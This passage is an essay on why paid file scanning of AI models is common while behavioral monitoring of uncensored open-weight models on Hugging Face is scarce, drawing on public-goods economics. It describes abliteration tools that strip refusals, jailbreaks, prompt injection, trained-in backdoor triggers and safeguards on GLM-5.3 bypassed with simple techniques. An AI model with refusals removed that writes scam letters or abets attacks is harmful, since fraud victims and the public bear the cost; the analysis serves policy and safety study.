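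A few medium-sized victims might manage it too. Suppose five banks each bear 10% of the loss and split the cost of the service equally. Each pays $200,000 and saves $250,000. If one drops out, the other four would each pay $250,000 to save $250,000, and would have no reason to continue. So each bank can see that its contribution matters. Olson also thought that small groups could often provide collective benefits that large groups could not.

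It's hard to say whether any company bears even 10% of the harm from modified models, because investigators often can't tell whether a fraud involved one. A company's share also depends on the law, since a bank bears more of the harm if it must refund its customers' losses.

Dourado would add that people sometimes make arrangements that economists fail to notice. For about 20 years, economists used beekeepers and apple farmers as an example of market failure, because the bees pollinated the orchards and the blossoms fed the bees, supposedly without any payment. Then the economist Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and farmers and learned that farmers routinely paid for pollination. Similarly, some company may already be paying for monitoring under a private contract.

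A farmer knows whose bees are in the orchard, but the fraud victims would have to find one another and agree on terms. If every pair among 10 million people needed a contract, that would take about 50 trillion contracts. One organization that dealt with each person separately would need only about 10 million, and Dourado points out that companies exist partly to reduce the number of negotiations. A bank, for example, already has an account for each customer and could add 10 cents to the annual fee.

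Collecting the money would then be easy, but the monitoring would help other banks' customers just as much, so a bank that charged for it would gain no advantage over one that didn't. A government can avoid this problem by taxing everybody, and public money does pay for some of the work on uncensored models. The premise that scattered victims won't pay together therefore applies only to voluntary payment. It is fairly convincing for individuals but much weaker for large institutions, because a low expected benefit from monitoring might explain their lack of spending just as well.

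### Why free scanning exists anyway

The free scan results on the Hub are also a public good, and several companies supply them. This suggests that companies can sometimes profit from providing a public good.

Olson faced the same puzzle with lobbying. Doctors benefit from laws that favor them whether or not they have paid for the lobbying, yet the American Medical Association was large, rich and politically powerful. Olson argued that doctors joined for other reasons. The association's local societies helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, and its journal was useful to them. In one Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received it. The association could withhold these benefits from doctors who didn't join. Its lobbying for the whole profession was a by-product, made possible by the members and resources that the benefits brought in.

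Olson's explanation of lobbies also applies well to software vendors. Protect AI and JFrog sell things they can withhold from people who don't pay, such as automatic blocking, and the same scanning operation produces the free labels.

A standard objection to by-product theories is that if an association charges extra to cover its lobbying, a rival could offer the same journal and legal help without lobbying, charge less, and take its members. Olson conceded in a footnote that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have nothing left over to spend on lobbying. Pecorino describes later work that supports this, finding that under perfect competition, a firm that sells a private good to fund a public one provides no more of the public good than voluntary giving would. Firms can provide more when their products differ somewhat and they can charge above the competitive price. In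 Pecorino's own model, if the number of such firms grows along with society, the amount of the public good grows without limit, while voluntary giving in a large society collapses.

The firms in Pecorino's model spend all their profits on the public good, as a charity selling calendars might. The model leaves out ordinary companies that keep their profits, such as scanning vendors, so its result applies to them only loosely. But the vendors may be safer from a cheaper rival than Olson's associations were. Most of the cost is in building the scanner, so a rival that refused to publish free results would save little and would give up the publicity. Olson's footnote also mentions the value of a "good name" won through public work, which is close to what the vendors get from the Hub.

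Hugging Face has an incentive to show scan results, much as a harbor has an incentive to build a lighthouse. Dourado explains that a harbor that collects fees from ships benefits from a lighthouse because more ships will then dock there. Coase found that private builders put up most of the lighthouses built in Britain in the seventeenth century, although economists long treated the lighthouse as the textbook public good because its owner can't easily charge passing ships.

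The need to attract and keep users gives Hugging Face less reason to monitor model behavior than to scan files for malware. People who download malware are users of the Hub, and they may leave if it happens often. People defrauded by someone using an uncensored model mostly aren't users, so protecting them brings in no extra visitors. Removing popular uncensored models could also drive some users away. Hugging Face might still act for other reasons, such as avoiding a scandal or pressure from lawmakers.

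Companies that give away a by-product also have some reason to limit it. Anderson and Moore describe two firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, that bought reports of unknown software flaws from researchers and passed them to their paying customers and the software's maker at the same time. Everybody who used the software benefited once its maker fixed the flaw, but the customers could protect themselves sooner. Anderson and Moore point out that such a firm could make its subscriptions more valuable by leaking flaws to attackers, who would then harm non-subscribers, though they don't accuse either firm of doing so. A scanning vendor has a milder version of the same conflict, because free protection that worked perfectly would leave it less to sell.

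Behavioral monitoring also has by-products, such as the studies of uncensored models by Alice and 10a Labs, but they are smaller because the paid work overlaps less with what the public needs. A scanning vendor that checks a popular model for a bank learns something every other user of that model would want to know. But if a testing company spends a month trying to make the bank's chatbot misbehave, it learns mainly about that chatbot, and the bank would probably object if the company published the results. The work doesn't require the company to download newly released uncensored models and find out which ones write the best scam letters.

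## Behavioral testing that companies do buy

Companies spend heavily on testing how their own AI models and chatbots behave, and sellers of behavioral tests have plenty of customers. A preference for scanning files over testing behavior therefore can't by itself explain the funding gap.

### How much companies spend

In August 2026, the investment firm Apax Digital led a $140 million funding round for Alice, the company whose abliterated models complied with nearly every harmful request. Alice (2026) said it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue and worked with eight of the top ten AI labs. It named Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist put Alice's value at $700 million to $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026).

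Some of that revenue comes from other work. Alice began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which tracked fraud rings and extremist networks for large consumer platforms, and its technology still protects users of Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon. Its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, but Alice doesn't say how large it is. Sixfold growth would bring annual AI revenue to about $18 million if it was $3 million in 2024, or about $60 million if it was $10 million.

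Palo Alto Networks sells behavioral tests as part of Prisma AIRS, the product that absorbed Protect AI's technology. In November 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue from more than 1,000 Prisma AIRS customers, an average of at most about $170,000 each. Some pay far more. A global payments company committed several million dollars, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). This revenue doesn't measure demand for testing alone, because Prisma AIRS also includes file scanning, filters and an inventory of the customer's AI systems, and most of the largest deals covered more than one part of the product.

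HiddenLayer also sells simulated attacks alongside its file scanner. Besides its corporate customers, it works for a leading AI developer with more than 700 million weekly users.

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails as well as answering questions. A week later, Promptfoo posted that it had joined OpenAI. The companies did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites an estimate that Promptfoo was worth $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $119 million.

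OpenAI says that more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies use Promptfoo's tools. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 350,000 developers have used the tools and 130,000 use them each month. These numbers are good evidence that large companies want behavioral testing, but weaker evidence that they pay for it, because Promptfoo gives its basic tools away and had only 23 employees to serve those users.

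Large security companies have also been buying AI security startups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight that spent more than $2 billion on them over 18 months, ending in autumn 2025. The prices it lists, some estimated, add up to nearly $2.6 billion, including $650 million for Protect AI. Forrester describes most of the other startups as filtering, monitoring or testing AI systems in use. If that is right, most of the remaining $1.9 billion went to companies that dealt mainly with behavior. Forrester also thinks the buyers were afraid of being the only large security company with no AI security product, so the prices partly reflect competition among vendors.

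### What the customer gets

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has built a customer chatbot and hires Palo Alto Networks to test it. The bank first names a target (the model, application or agent to attack) and gives the address where software can send it messages. If the chatbot runs on the bank's private network, the bank can open a secure connection for the test and close it afterwards.

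Next, a profiling program collects information about the target, such as the tools it can use and the words it isn't supposed to say. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming*, a second program uses this profile to design attacks, so a chatbot that can look up account balances would face different attacks from one that only gives out branch opening hours.

The attacks also come from a library of known techniques, which the company updates every two weeks, and customers can add their own. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* explains that the software sends each prompt repeatedly because AI systems don't always give the same answer. Repetition makes rare failures much easier to find. If an attack works one time in 20, a single attempt has a 5% chance of finding the problem, while 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance.

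Two kinds of attack are especially common. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a customer's letter, in the hope that the model will follow it.

The bank then receives a report with the share of attacks that succeeded, a risk score from 0 to 100 and a record of each attack. Security staff can see how someone could extract another customer's balance and fix that before they deal with rude answers. The bank also gets a shorter version for executives and board meetings.

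The usual fix is a filter, also called a guardrail, which checks messages going into and out of the model and blocks the bad ones. Palo Alto Networks' software recommends a filter setting for each kind of failure it finds. HiddenLayer promises filter recommendations with its test reports in *Simulate Attacks on Your AI*. Lakera, one of the startups on Forrester's list, sells a test called Lakera Red and a filter called Lakera Guard, according to SecurityWeek. The bank can retest the chatbot after turning on the filter and whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

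A vendor that sells both testing and a filter has an incentive to find failures, since each one gives the company being tested a reason to buy the filter. The company has some protection against exaggeration because it can read the recorded attacks and try them itself. It can also cancel if the filter blocks too many of the company's ordinary customers.

A filter helps only the people who use the system it is attached to. The bank can put one in front of its chatbot, but a fraudster who runs an uncensored model on a laptop can leave it out. Commercial testing therefore usually leads to a fix the customer can make, while someone who finds a dangerous derivative on the Hub cannot add a filter to the copies other people run.

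### What the customer stands to lose

Vendors mostly sell these tests as protection for the customer. HiddenLayer says its automated red-teaming helps businesses protect sensitive data and intellectual property. OpenAI says Promptfoo's technology will help Frontier customers find problems such as data leaks and the misuse of an agent's tools. If a bank's agent followed instructions hidden in a letter, it might send a payment to the wrong account, and the bank would have to recover or replace the money.

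Some of the tests protect only the buyer's image. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks added checks for whether a system endorses a competitor, supports a political party or candidate, or says things that make its owner look bad. If a bank's chatbot recommends a rival bank, the customer who takes the advice may be happy, and only the first bank has a reason to pay to prevent the recommendation.

Companies also worry about lawsuits and regulators. Alice warns them that customer-service agents bought from outside suppliers create "hidden liability", and OpenAI wants Promptfoo's technology to help businesses document their testing for compliance. A company with such records could at least show that it had looked for problems before launch.

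Testing also helps companies launch products sooner. Webster and D'Angelo found that security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. An analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) said that businesses now insist on behavioral tests before agents access live systems, and that AI suppliers who can't meet this demand will lose deals. OpenAI therefore had its own sales to protect when it bought Promptfoo.

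However, some commercial tests look for harm to strangers. For instance, Palo Alto Networks' attack library includes requests for help with cybercrime. If the bank's chatbot helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital would suffer most, but a screenshot of the conversation in the news could embarrass the bank.

The tests that companies buy therefore check for some of the same behavior as behavioral monitoring, using similar methods. Palo Alto Networks' software can test other developers' models, so a customer could in principle download an uncensored model, run it on a server and test it. The software is already on sale, but customers would have to want to pay to test a stranger's model.

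### A grid of four kinds of checking

Checks on AI models differ in whether they inspect files or behavior, and in whether the harm they look for falls mainly on the buyer or on other people.

| | Harm falls mainly on the payer | Harm falls mainly on others |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects files | Guardian, JFrog's Xray and Curation, and HiddenLayer's scanner. Customers pay for subscriptions. | Free scan labels on the Hub. Vendors apparently supply them partly as advertising. |
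| Tests behavior | Red-teaming and filters from Alice, Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer and Lakera. Customers pay for subscriptions. | Tests of uncensored models by Sokhansanj, Tech Against Terrorism and the UK AI Security Institute. Occasional studies and some public money pay for them. |

Most of the money goes to checks in the left-hand column, whether they inspect files or behavior. A customer may buy both kinds from one supplier. According to Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025), the company released its model-file scanner and its automated red-teaming for Prisma AIRS in October 2025. The release of the red-teaming product suggests that companies are willing to pay for more than file checks.

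This supports the idea that companies buy protection against their own losses. But the grid contains only known examples, so the evidence that companies buy tests of their own products is stronger than the evidence that nobody buys tests of other people's.

### Cases that are hard to place

A backdoor trained into the bank's letter-summarizing model belongs in the lower left of the grid, which implies that banks will pay to detect one. But the red-teaming descriptions from Palo Alto Networks list jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and cybercrime among the attacks, and don't mention searching for unknown triggers.

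A test might not be worth much even if a vendor offered one. Suppose the trigger is a single eight-digit reference number. There are 100 million possibilities, so a tester who sends 10,000 letters with different random numbers has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it. In the earlier formula, the bank's possible loss, L_own, may be large, but e, the share of harm that the test prevents, is close to zero. The grid, which shows who would want protection, doesn't account for whether anyone knows how to provide it. The bank might do better to accept models only from developers it trusts, a rule that Guardian can already enforce.

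A company can also remove a model's refusals by accident when it trains the model further. HiddenLayer tells potential customers that retraining and finetuning "create new vulnerabilities weekly". That is a sales claim without published numbers, but it shows HiddenLayer sees a market for testing companies' own finetunes. Palo Alto Networks expects many more businesses to train their own versions of open-weight models. In November 2026 it announced a plan to buy Applied Compute, a startup that does this training for companies, for $4.5 billion in stock.

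Suppose the bank finetunes an open-weight model for its chatbot, and a red-team test shows that the model no longer refuses to write scam letters. The bank adds a filter and the chatbot passes the next test, which is the result the bank paid for. But the filter doesn't change the model's weights. If someone at the bank later uploads the weights to the Hub without the filter, anyone can download a model that writes scam letters.

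When the bank shares the weights, testing them therefore moves from the lower left to the lower right of the grid. The first test would also have protected the public if the bank had retrained the model to refuse, but adding a filter is often quicker. So a paid test of an application is weak evidence about the safety of the model inside it.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to classify because they may suffer when other people misuse their work. Ynetnews' *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue* lists NVIDIA, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, among Alice's customers and partners. Alice has also announced a partnership with Inflection AI and AI21 to improve Nemotron's safety. So at least some safety work on open-weight models has commercial backing.

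A developer can train its model to refuse more dangerous requests before release, but it can't undo the changes people make after downloading the weights. A developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment would therefore get more for its money by testing the original model than by tracking thousands of derivatives. If it did track them, that work would belong on the left or the right of the grid depending on how much of the damage fell on its reputation, which nobody outside the company could measure.

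This reasoning could become circular. If someone judges whether a developer had enough to lose by whether it paid for monitoring, the grid will fit every possible outcome. To make a real prediction, they would have to estimate the developer's losses before looking at what it spent.

Security companies, including Alice, publish studies of uncensored models for publicity. These studies belong in the lower right of the grid, where it predicts little money. Such work can still be fairly large. In November 2026, Alice published ViSAFE Bench, a test of 14 image-generation models with 1,510 prompts designed to produce harmful pictures. If each model received every prompt once, the test involved 21,140 attempts, slightly more than the UK institute's fraud study.

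Alice's test compared 14 models. Half of the outputs were unsafe, and some models with high refusal rates still produced unsafe images. The results are useful to people who will never buy anything from Alice, but a fixed comparison isn't ongoing monitoring.

### Where the grid predicts badly

The grid's predictions are least accurate for the AI labs that hire Alice. Eight of the ten top labs work with Alice. If a lab's model gives someone instructions for a bomb, the people near the bomb suffer the worst harm, so a strict reader of the grid would put the test in the lower right and predict that the lab won't pay for it. But the labs' reputations and sales are also at stake, and some of their staff presumably care about preventing deaths for its own sake.

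Who will pay therefore seems to depend less on who is directly harmed than on whether people will blame the buyer and whether the buyer can fix the problem. A lab that serves a model from its own computers meets both conditions, since the public knows whose model it is and the lab can retrain it or add a filter. The maker of an uncensored derivative may be anonymous and not want to fix anything. The original developer may get some of the blame but no longer controls the copies.

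The right-hand column of the grid also groups together two checks with very different coverage. Free file scans cover the whole Hub, while behavioral tests have covered very little of it. The likely reason is that free scans are a by-product of scanning that customers pay for. Who bears the harm can't explain the difference, because both checks mainly protect people who don't pay for them.

Alice's older business is the most awkward case because it is much closer to monitoring the Hub than testing a bank's chatbot is. For most of the past decade, Alice tracked fraud, extremism and coordinated manipulation for large platforms, which paid for protection against people who were harming their users. It now uses the dataset from that work, called Rabbit Hole, to design attacks on AI models, so a company that already sells model testing also has years of information about how criminals behave.

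A platform such as TikTok has a reason to pay for this work even though the fraudsters steal from its users rather than from the company. Victims meet the fraudsters on TikTok, so they may blame the company and leave. The company can also act on what it finds by deleting the fraudsters' accounts. Hugging Face can delete a model too, but a scam letter written with that model reaches its victim by email, and neither the victim nor Hugging Face is likely to learn which model was used.

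## Other explanations for the difference in funding

Several other explanations don't depend directly on who bears the harm. Behavioral tests may cost too much, people may disagree about what the results mean, and nobody may be able to do anything useful in response to a warning. The harm may also be too small to justify much spending, and the Hub's owner may prefer not to police its users.

### The cost of running a model

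A file scanner can finish in seconds on an ordinary computer, while a behavioral test has to run the model to generate answers, usually on an expensive graphics processor. If cost were the whole explanation, companies would buy few behavioral tests of any kind.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* has enough detail for a rough estimate of the cost of testing a model's behavior. Sokhansanj ran the models on one rented machine with an NVIDIA GH200 chip and allowed up to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, so 50 requests produce at most 250,000 tokens per model. If the machine generates 50 tokens a second and costs $2 an hour, generating that many takes 83 minutes. Installing the model takes another ten, which brings the cost to about $3.11 per model. The estimate for the file scan uses ModelShield's median time of 12.3 seconds and assumes an ordinary server costs 10 cents an hour.

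| | File scan | Behavioral test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per model | 12.3 seconds | 93 minutes |
| Cost per model | $0.0003 | $3.11 |
| One day's uploads (2,500 repositories) | $0.85 | $7,780 |
| One year's uploads | $310 | $2.8 million |

The hourly prices and the writing speed are assumptions, so only the rough size of the difference matters. The figure for behavioral tests is probably too high for most models, because few answers use all 5,000 tokens and one machine can work on many requests at once. It is too low for the largest models, because a model with more than about 48 billion weights at 16 bits each won't fit in the chip's 96 gigabytes of memory. The estimate also leaves out the costs of grading and staff.

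Even so, a gap of roughly 9,000 to one helps explain why security firms scan files across the whole Hub for free but don't offer free behavioral tests.

But a monitor doesn't need to test everything. At the rate 10a Labs reported, people publish about 338 original uncensored models a month, and testing them all would cost about $1,050 a month in computing. On the same assumptions, testing all 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study would have taken the one machine 18 months but cost only about $27,000. That is a lot for a researcher without outside funding, but very little for a large security company. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why tests cover so little of the Hub than for why nobody pays to keep testing the most worrying models.

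### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

A company might hesitate to pay for monitoring because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and some of its customers would reject the monitor's judgments. Scanning model files for malicious code is less controversial, since hardly anyone defends a program that steals passwords.

GPT-5's grades closely matched Sokhansanj's own, which suggests that people can usually agree on what a model did. But they disagree about whether the answer was bad. Some of Sokhansanj's requests broke only Chinese rules, so no single "safe" label would suit readers in both China and Europe. Even unmodified models from China often answered these requests.

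Philipp Emanuel Weidmann believes models should not refuse any request. He develops Heretic, a free program that abliterates models automatically. He told NPR that AI is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use models because models are tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and he fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

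Uncensored models also have uses that most people would approve of. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

Hunter also worries about abliterated models, some of which cheerfully encourage a user who plans to build a bomb. He imagines the effect on somebody who has no other social contact. Weidmann's comparison with a search engine leaves out this part of the danger, because a search engine doesn't encourage its users.

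Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objects mainly to the way people distribute the models. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made models to everyone is different. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how abliteration works, told the same reporter that he felt "a bit torn".

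Even a frank description of a modified model may not show whether it is intended for misuse. The makers of one modified version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, advertise it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. But companies also hire people to break into their own systems, and that work is ordinarily called "offensive security" too.

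These disputes make it hard to decide which models to delete. A monitor can still publish how often a model writes a usable scam letter and let readers draw their own conclusions. Companies can still buy red-teaming, because the customer decides what counts as a failure. For example, a bank can treat its chatbot recommending a rival as a failure even if nobody else agrees. The disputes become a problem when one person pays to restrict what somebody else uses, as monitoring often would.

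### What a warning would let anyone do

A company that learns of a malicious file can block it. If a monitor finds that a new modified model is very good at writing scam letters, the host could delete the model, but other people's copies would remain. Casper and colleagues still think deletion can make a model much less accessible.

Even the uploader can't recall every copy of a model after making it public. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a permanent, irrevocable license to copy and distribute it through the site. If the uploader closes their account, Hugging Face doesn't delete other users' copies.

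Models deleted from one site can quickly reappear on another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, many of which users had made to generate pornography. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organized an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

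A host could instead limit access, for example by making users log in or accept conditions. Sokhansanj points out that copies uploaded by third parties may not keep the original developer's login requirement, so people can download them without being tracked.

People can also make their own uncensored models, and as this gets easier, deleting ready-made versions achieves less. According to Sokhansanj, one team used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. NPR found that a user needs two lines of instructions, and sometimes only a few minutes, to uncensor a model with Heretic.

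Deletion could still stop some people if it happened quickly. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new model, and 50 of them download it each week. If the host deletes it after two weeks, 100 already have it. If two thirds of the other 900 find another copy or make their own, deletion stops the remaining 300. After 20 weeks, all 1,000 have the model, so deletion stops nobody. A one-off study that takes a year to publish would therefore be of little use for deleting models in time, while continuous monitoring might be worth paying for.

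Some responses to a dangerous model don't require anyone to delete anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because the model could build complete cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models. Software companies could likewise use a warning that open models are catching up to decide how quickly to fix flaws. But one careful test of each major new model would provide most of that warning, since modified models get most of their skills from the models they are based on.

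Developers could use the findings to prepare their next release. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that removing whole scientific subjects from the training data can limit a model's dangerous knowledge of biology, even after somebody tampers with the model. The method works poorly for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It may not work for hacking either, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

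A serious alternative to the payer explanation is that companies don't pay for monitoring because they have no remedy when it finds a problem. Even a bank that bore all the harm from a modified model shouldn't pay for a warning that changes nothing. But the two explanations overlap, since warnings change little partly because people who chose an uncensored model want to keep it.

### Whether the harm justifies the spending

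Companies may also be right to spend little on monitoring. In 2024, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already make possible. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

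The same reasoning applies to a monitor's benefits. If a fraudster can write nearly as good a scam letter with an ordinary model, deleting an uncensored one prevents almost no fraud, however harmful its answers look in a test.

Since then, open models have improved enough to weaken the marginal-risk argument as it applies to cyberattacks. Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. These tests are close to the comparison the marginal-risk argument calls for, because they measure the open model against tools attackers could otherwise use. The US government's Center for AI Standards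 and Innovation has also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skills.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

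Both sides of the dispute over open models have money at stake. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants caution, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy the main site for sharing open models. Anthropic's financial interest also explains why it would pay to test another company's model.

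The findings about GLM-5.3 don't make an equally good case for monitoring its derivatives. If simple tricks usually defeat the original's safeguards, removing them mostly adds convenience. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once they removed its restrictions. That is an increase from an already high rate.

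Most of the evidence of real misuse of uncensored language models is anecdotal. NPR reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show interest in using the models for crime, but not that the models made a crime possible.

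The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models than for language models. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. These models produce the harmful material themselves, and a web search is no substitute for them. Doubts about harm may justify spending little on monitoring some language models, but not these image models.

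### What Hugging Face gains and loses

Hugging Face probably removes malware mainly to keep its users, some of whom pay for services such as expert support and servers for running models. Its contractual liability for the files on the Hub is small. Users download files at their own risk under its 2022 terms, which limit most claims to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service.

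Hugging Face's rules also let it act on dangerous behavior. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the policy's ban on malicious code, which also covers content that attempts to generate such code. Hugging Face promises "immediate action" against clear violations. A model that writes ransomware on request could fall under this ban. However, removing a model's refusals isn't itself a violation, and Stokel-Walker notes that an uncensored model's maker may not have designed it for attacks.

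Hugging Face also leaves some of the work to uploaders. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders in Australia, and perhaps elsewhere, must take steps before uploading a model to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material. The company can delete content, close accounts and extend its rules to new kinds of content as the technology changes.

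Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which by its maker's own count refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

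A host that polices behavior also has to defend its choices and may be accused of political bias, which is unlikely when it deletes a password stealer. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing a rule against impersonating people without consent, which would seem to cover both presidents.

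Strict enforcement might drive away users too. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models. NVIDIA, the Hub's largest contributor of open models and data, has promised to keep the site open to models "from every model builder". It also says its engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation there, so the purchase could lead to more behavioral testing.

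Hugging Face currently relies heavily on other people to find problems. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred to let users and model authors settle their conflicts, "intervening only when necessary." Reporting a repository through the site opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A woman who found a model made to produce pornography of her would therefore have to report it publicly or send an email.

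If Hugging Face prefers not to police behavior, it may fail to act even when others monitor for free. In July 2025, journalists sent it links to models for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some of the models but not all, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. The host's interests are partly an example of the payer explanation, since few of the victims are its customers. Those interests also give other funders less reason to pay for monitoring, because they can't count on Hugging Face to act on the results.

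### Cases where the explanations disagree

Comparing different kinds of checks helps separate the explanations.

| Check | Costly to run? | Results disputed? | Can the payer act? | Would the payer bear the harm? | Who pays or does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a company's downloads | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | The company |
| Red-teaming a company's chatbot | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | The company |
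| Monitoring uncensored models | Only in bulk | Often | Partly | Mostly no | Researchers and occasional funders |
| Finding sexual deepfake models of real people | No | Rarely | Partly | No | Journalists, in the cases above |

Companies buy commercial red-teaming even though it is expensive and its results are open to dispute, so neither factor alone can explain the difference in funding. But a company that buys red-teaming both bears the harm and can fix the problem, so its purchase doesn't show whether bearing the harm or being able to fix the problem matters more.

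Trained-in backdoors help distinguish between these explanations. A backdoor in a bank's model would harm the bank itself, but the bank has little reason to pay for a test that probably won't find the trigger.

The explanations based on cost, disagreement and unproven harm fit the deepfake models least well. Many had explicit file names, so the journalists could find them without running the models. Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without consent, and the harm to the women involved was plain. Even so, one model had been on the Hub for almost five months. The remaining explanations are that deletion is only a partial remedy and that the people harmed were not the ones who would have to pay.

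Civitai could not recall copies of these models either, but it banned them under pressure from the companies that process its payments. The comparison with Hugging Face is imperfect, because the two sites have different businesses and a ban on models of real people is easier to enforce than a ban on models that help with fraud. But the models were the same, and Civitai acted without a complete remedy once hosting them threatened its revenue.

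## What happens to spending when law or liability moves the cost

If companies don't buy monitoring because other people bear the harm, a law that charges companies for that harm should lead them to buy it. Nobody seems to have tried this with modified language models yet. But governments have made social networks responsible for what their users post, and Australia now has rules for sites that host AI models.

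### Content moderation

In 2017 Germany passed a law that gave large social networks 24 hours to delete obviously illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Two years later, a British parliamentary committee reported that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, which had a far smaller share of Facebook's users. The committee took this as evidence that legislation can work. It probably is, although Facebook already had moderators in Berlin before the law passed, and some of them reviewed posts from other countries.

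Advertisers got a similar result without a law. In 2017 large companies pulled their ads from YouTube after finding them next to extremist videos. That December, after more bad press about disturbing children's videos, YouTube's chief executive promised that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. Throughout that time, Section 230, a 1996 US law, protected Meta from most lawsuits over its users' posts, so US liability can't explain most of the spending. Some of the money went toward complying with European rules and some toward keeping advertisers and users, but the total can't be divided between these purposes.

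If companies pay to prevent the harms that cost them money, a law isn't the only way to change their spending. Anyone who can make harm to strangers expensive for a company can also do it, as payment processors did for Civitai.

A legal duty may also lead a company to pay only for what the regulator measures. In October 2026, the social network X gave Ofcom, the British communications regulator, its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terrorist posts (Ofcom, 2026). X now responds faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom still has serious concerns about how well X removes illegal posts. X can answer complaints faster without looking for illegal posts that users haven't reported.

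The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires more active checking. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, which comes close to requiring them to buy outside monitoring.

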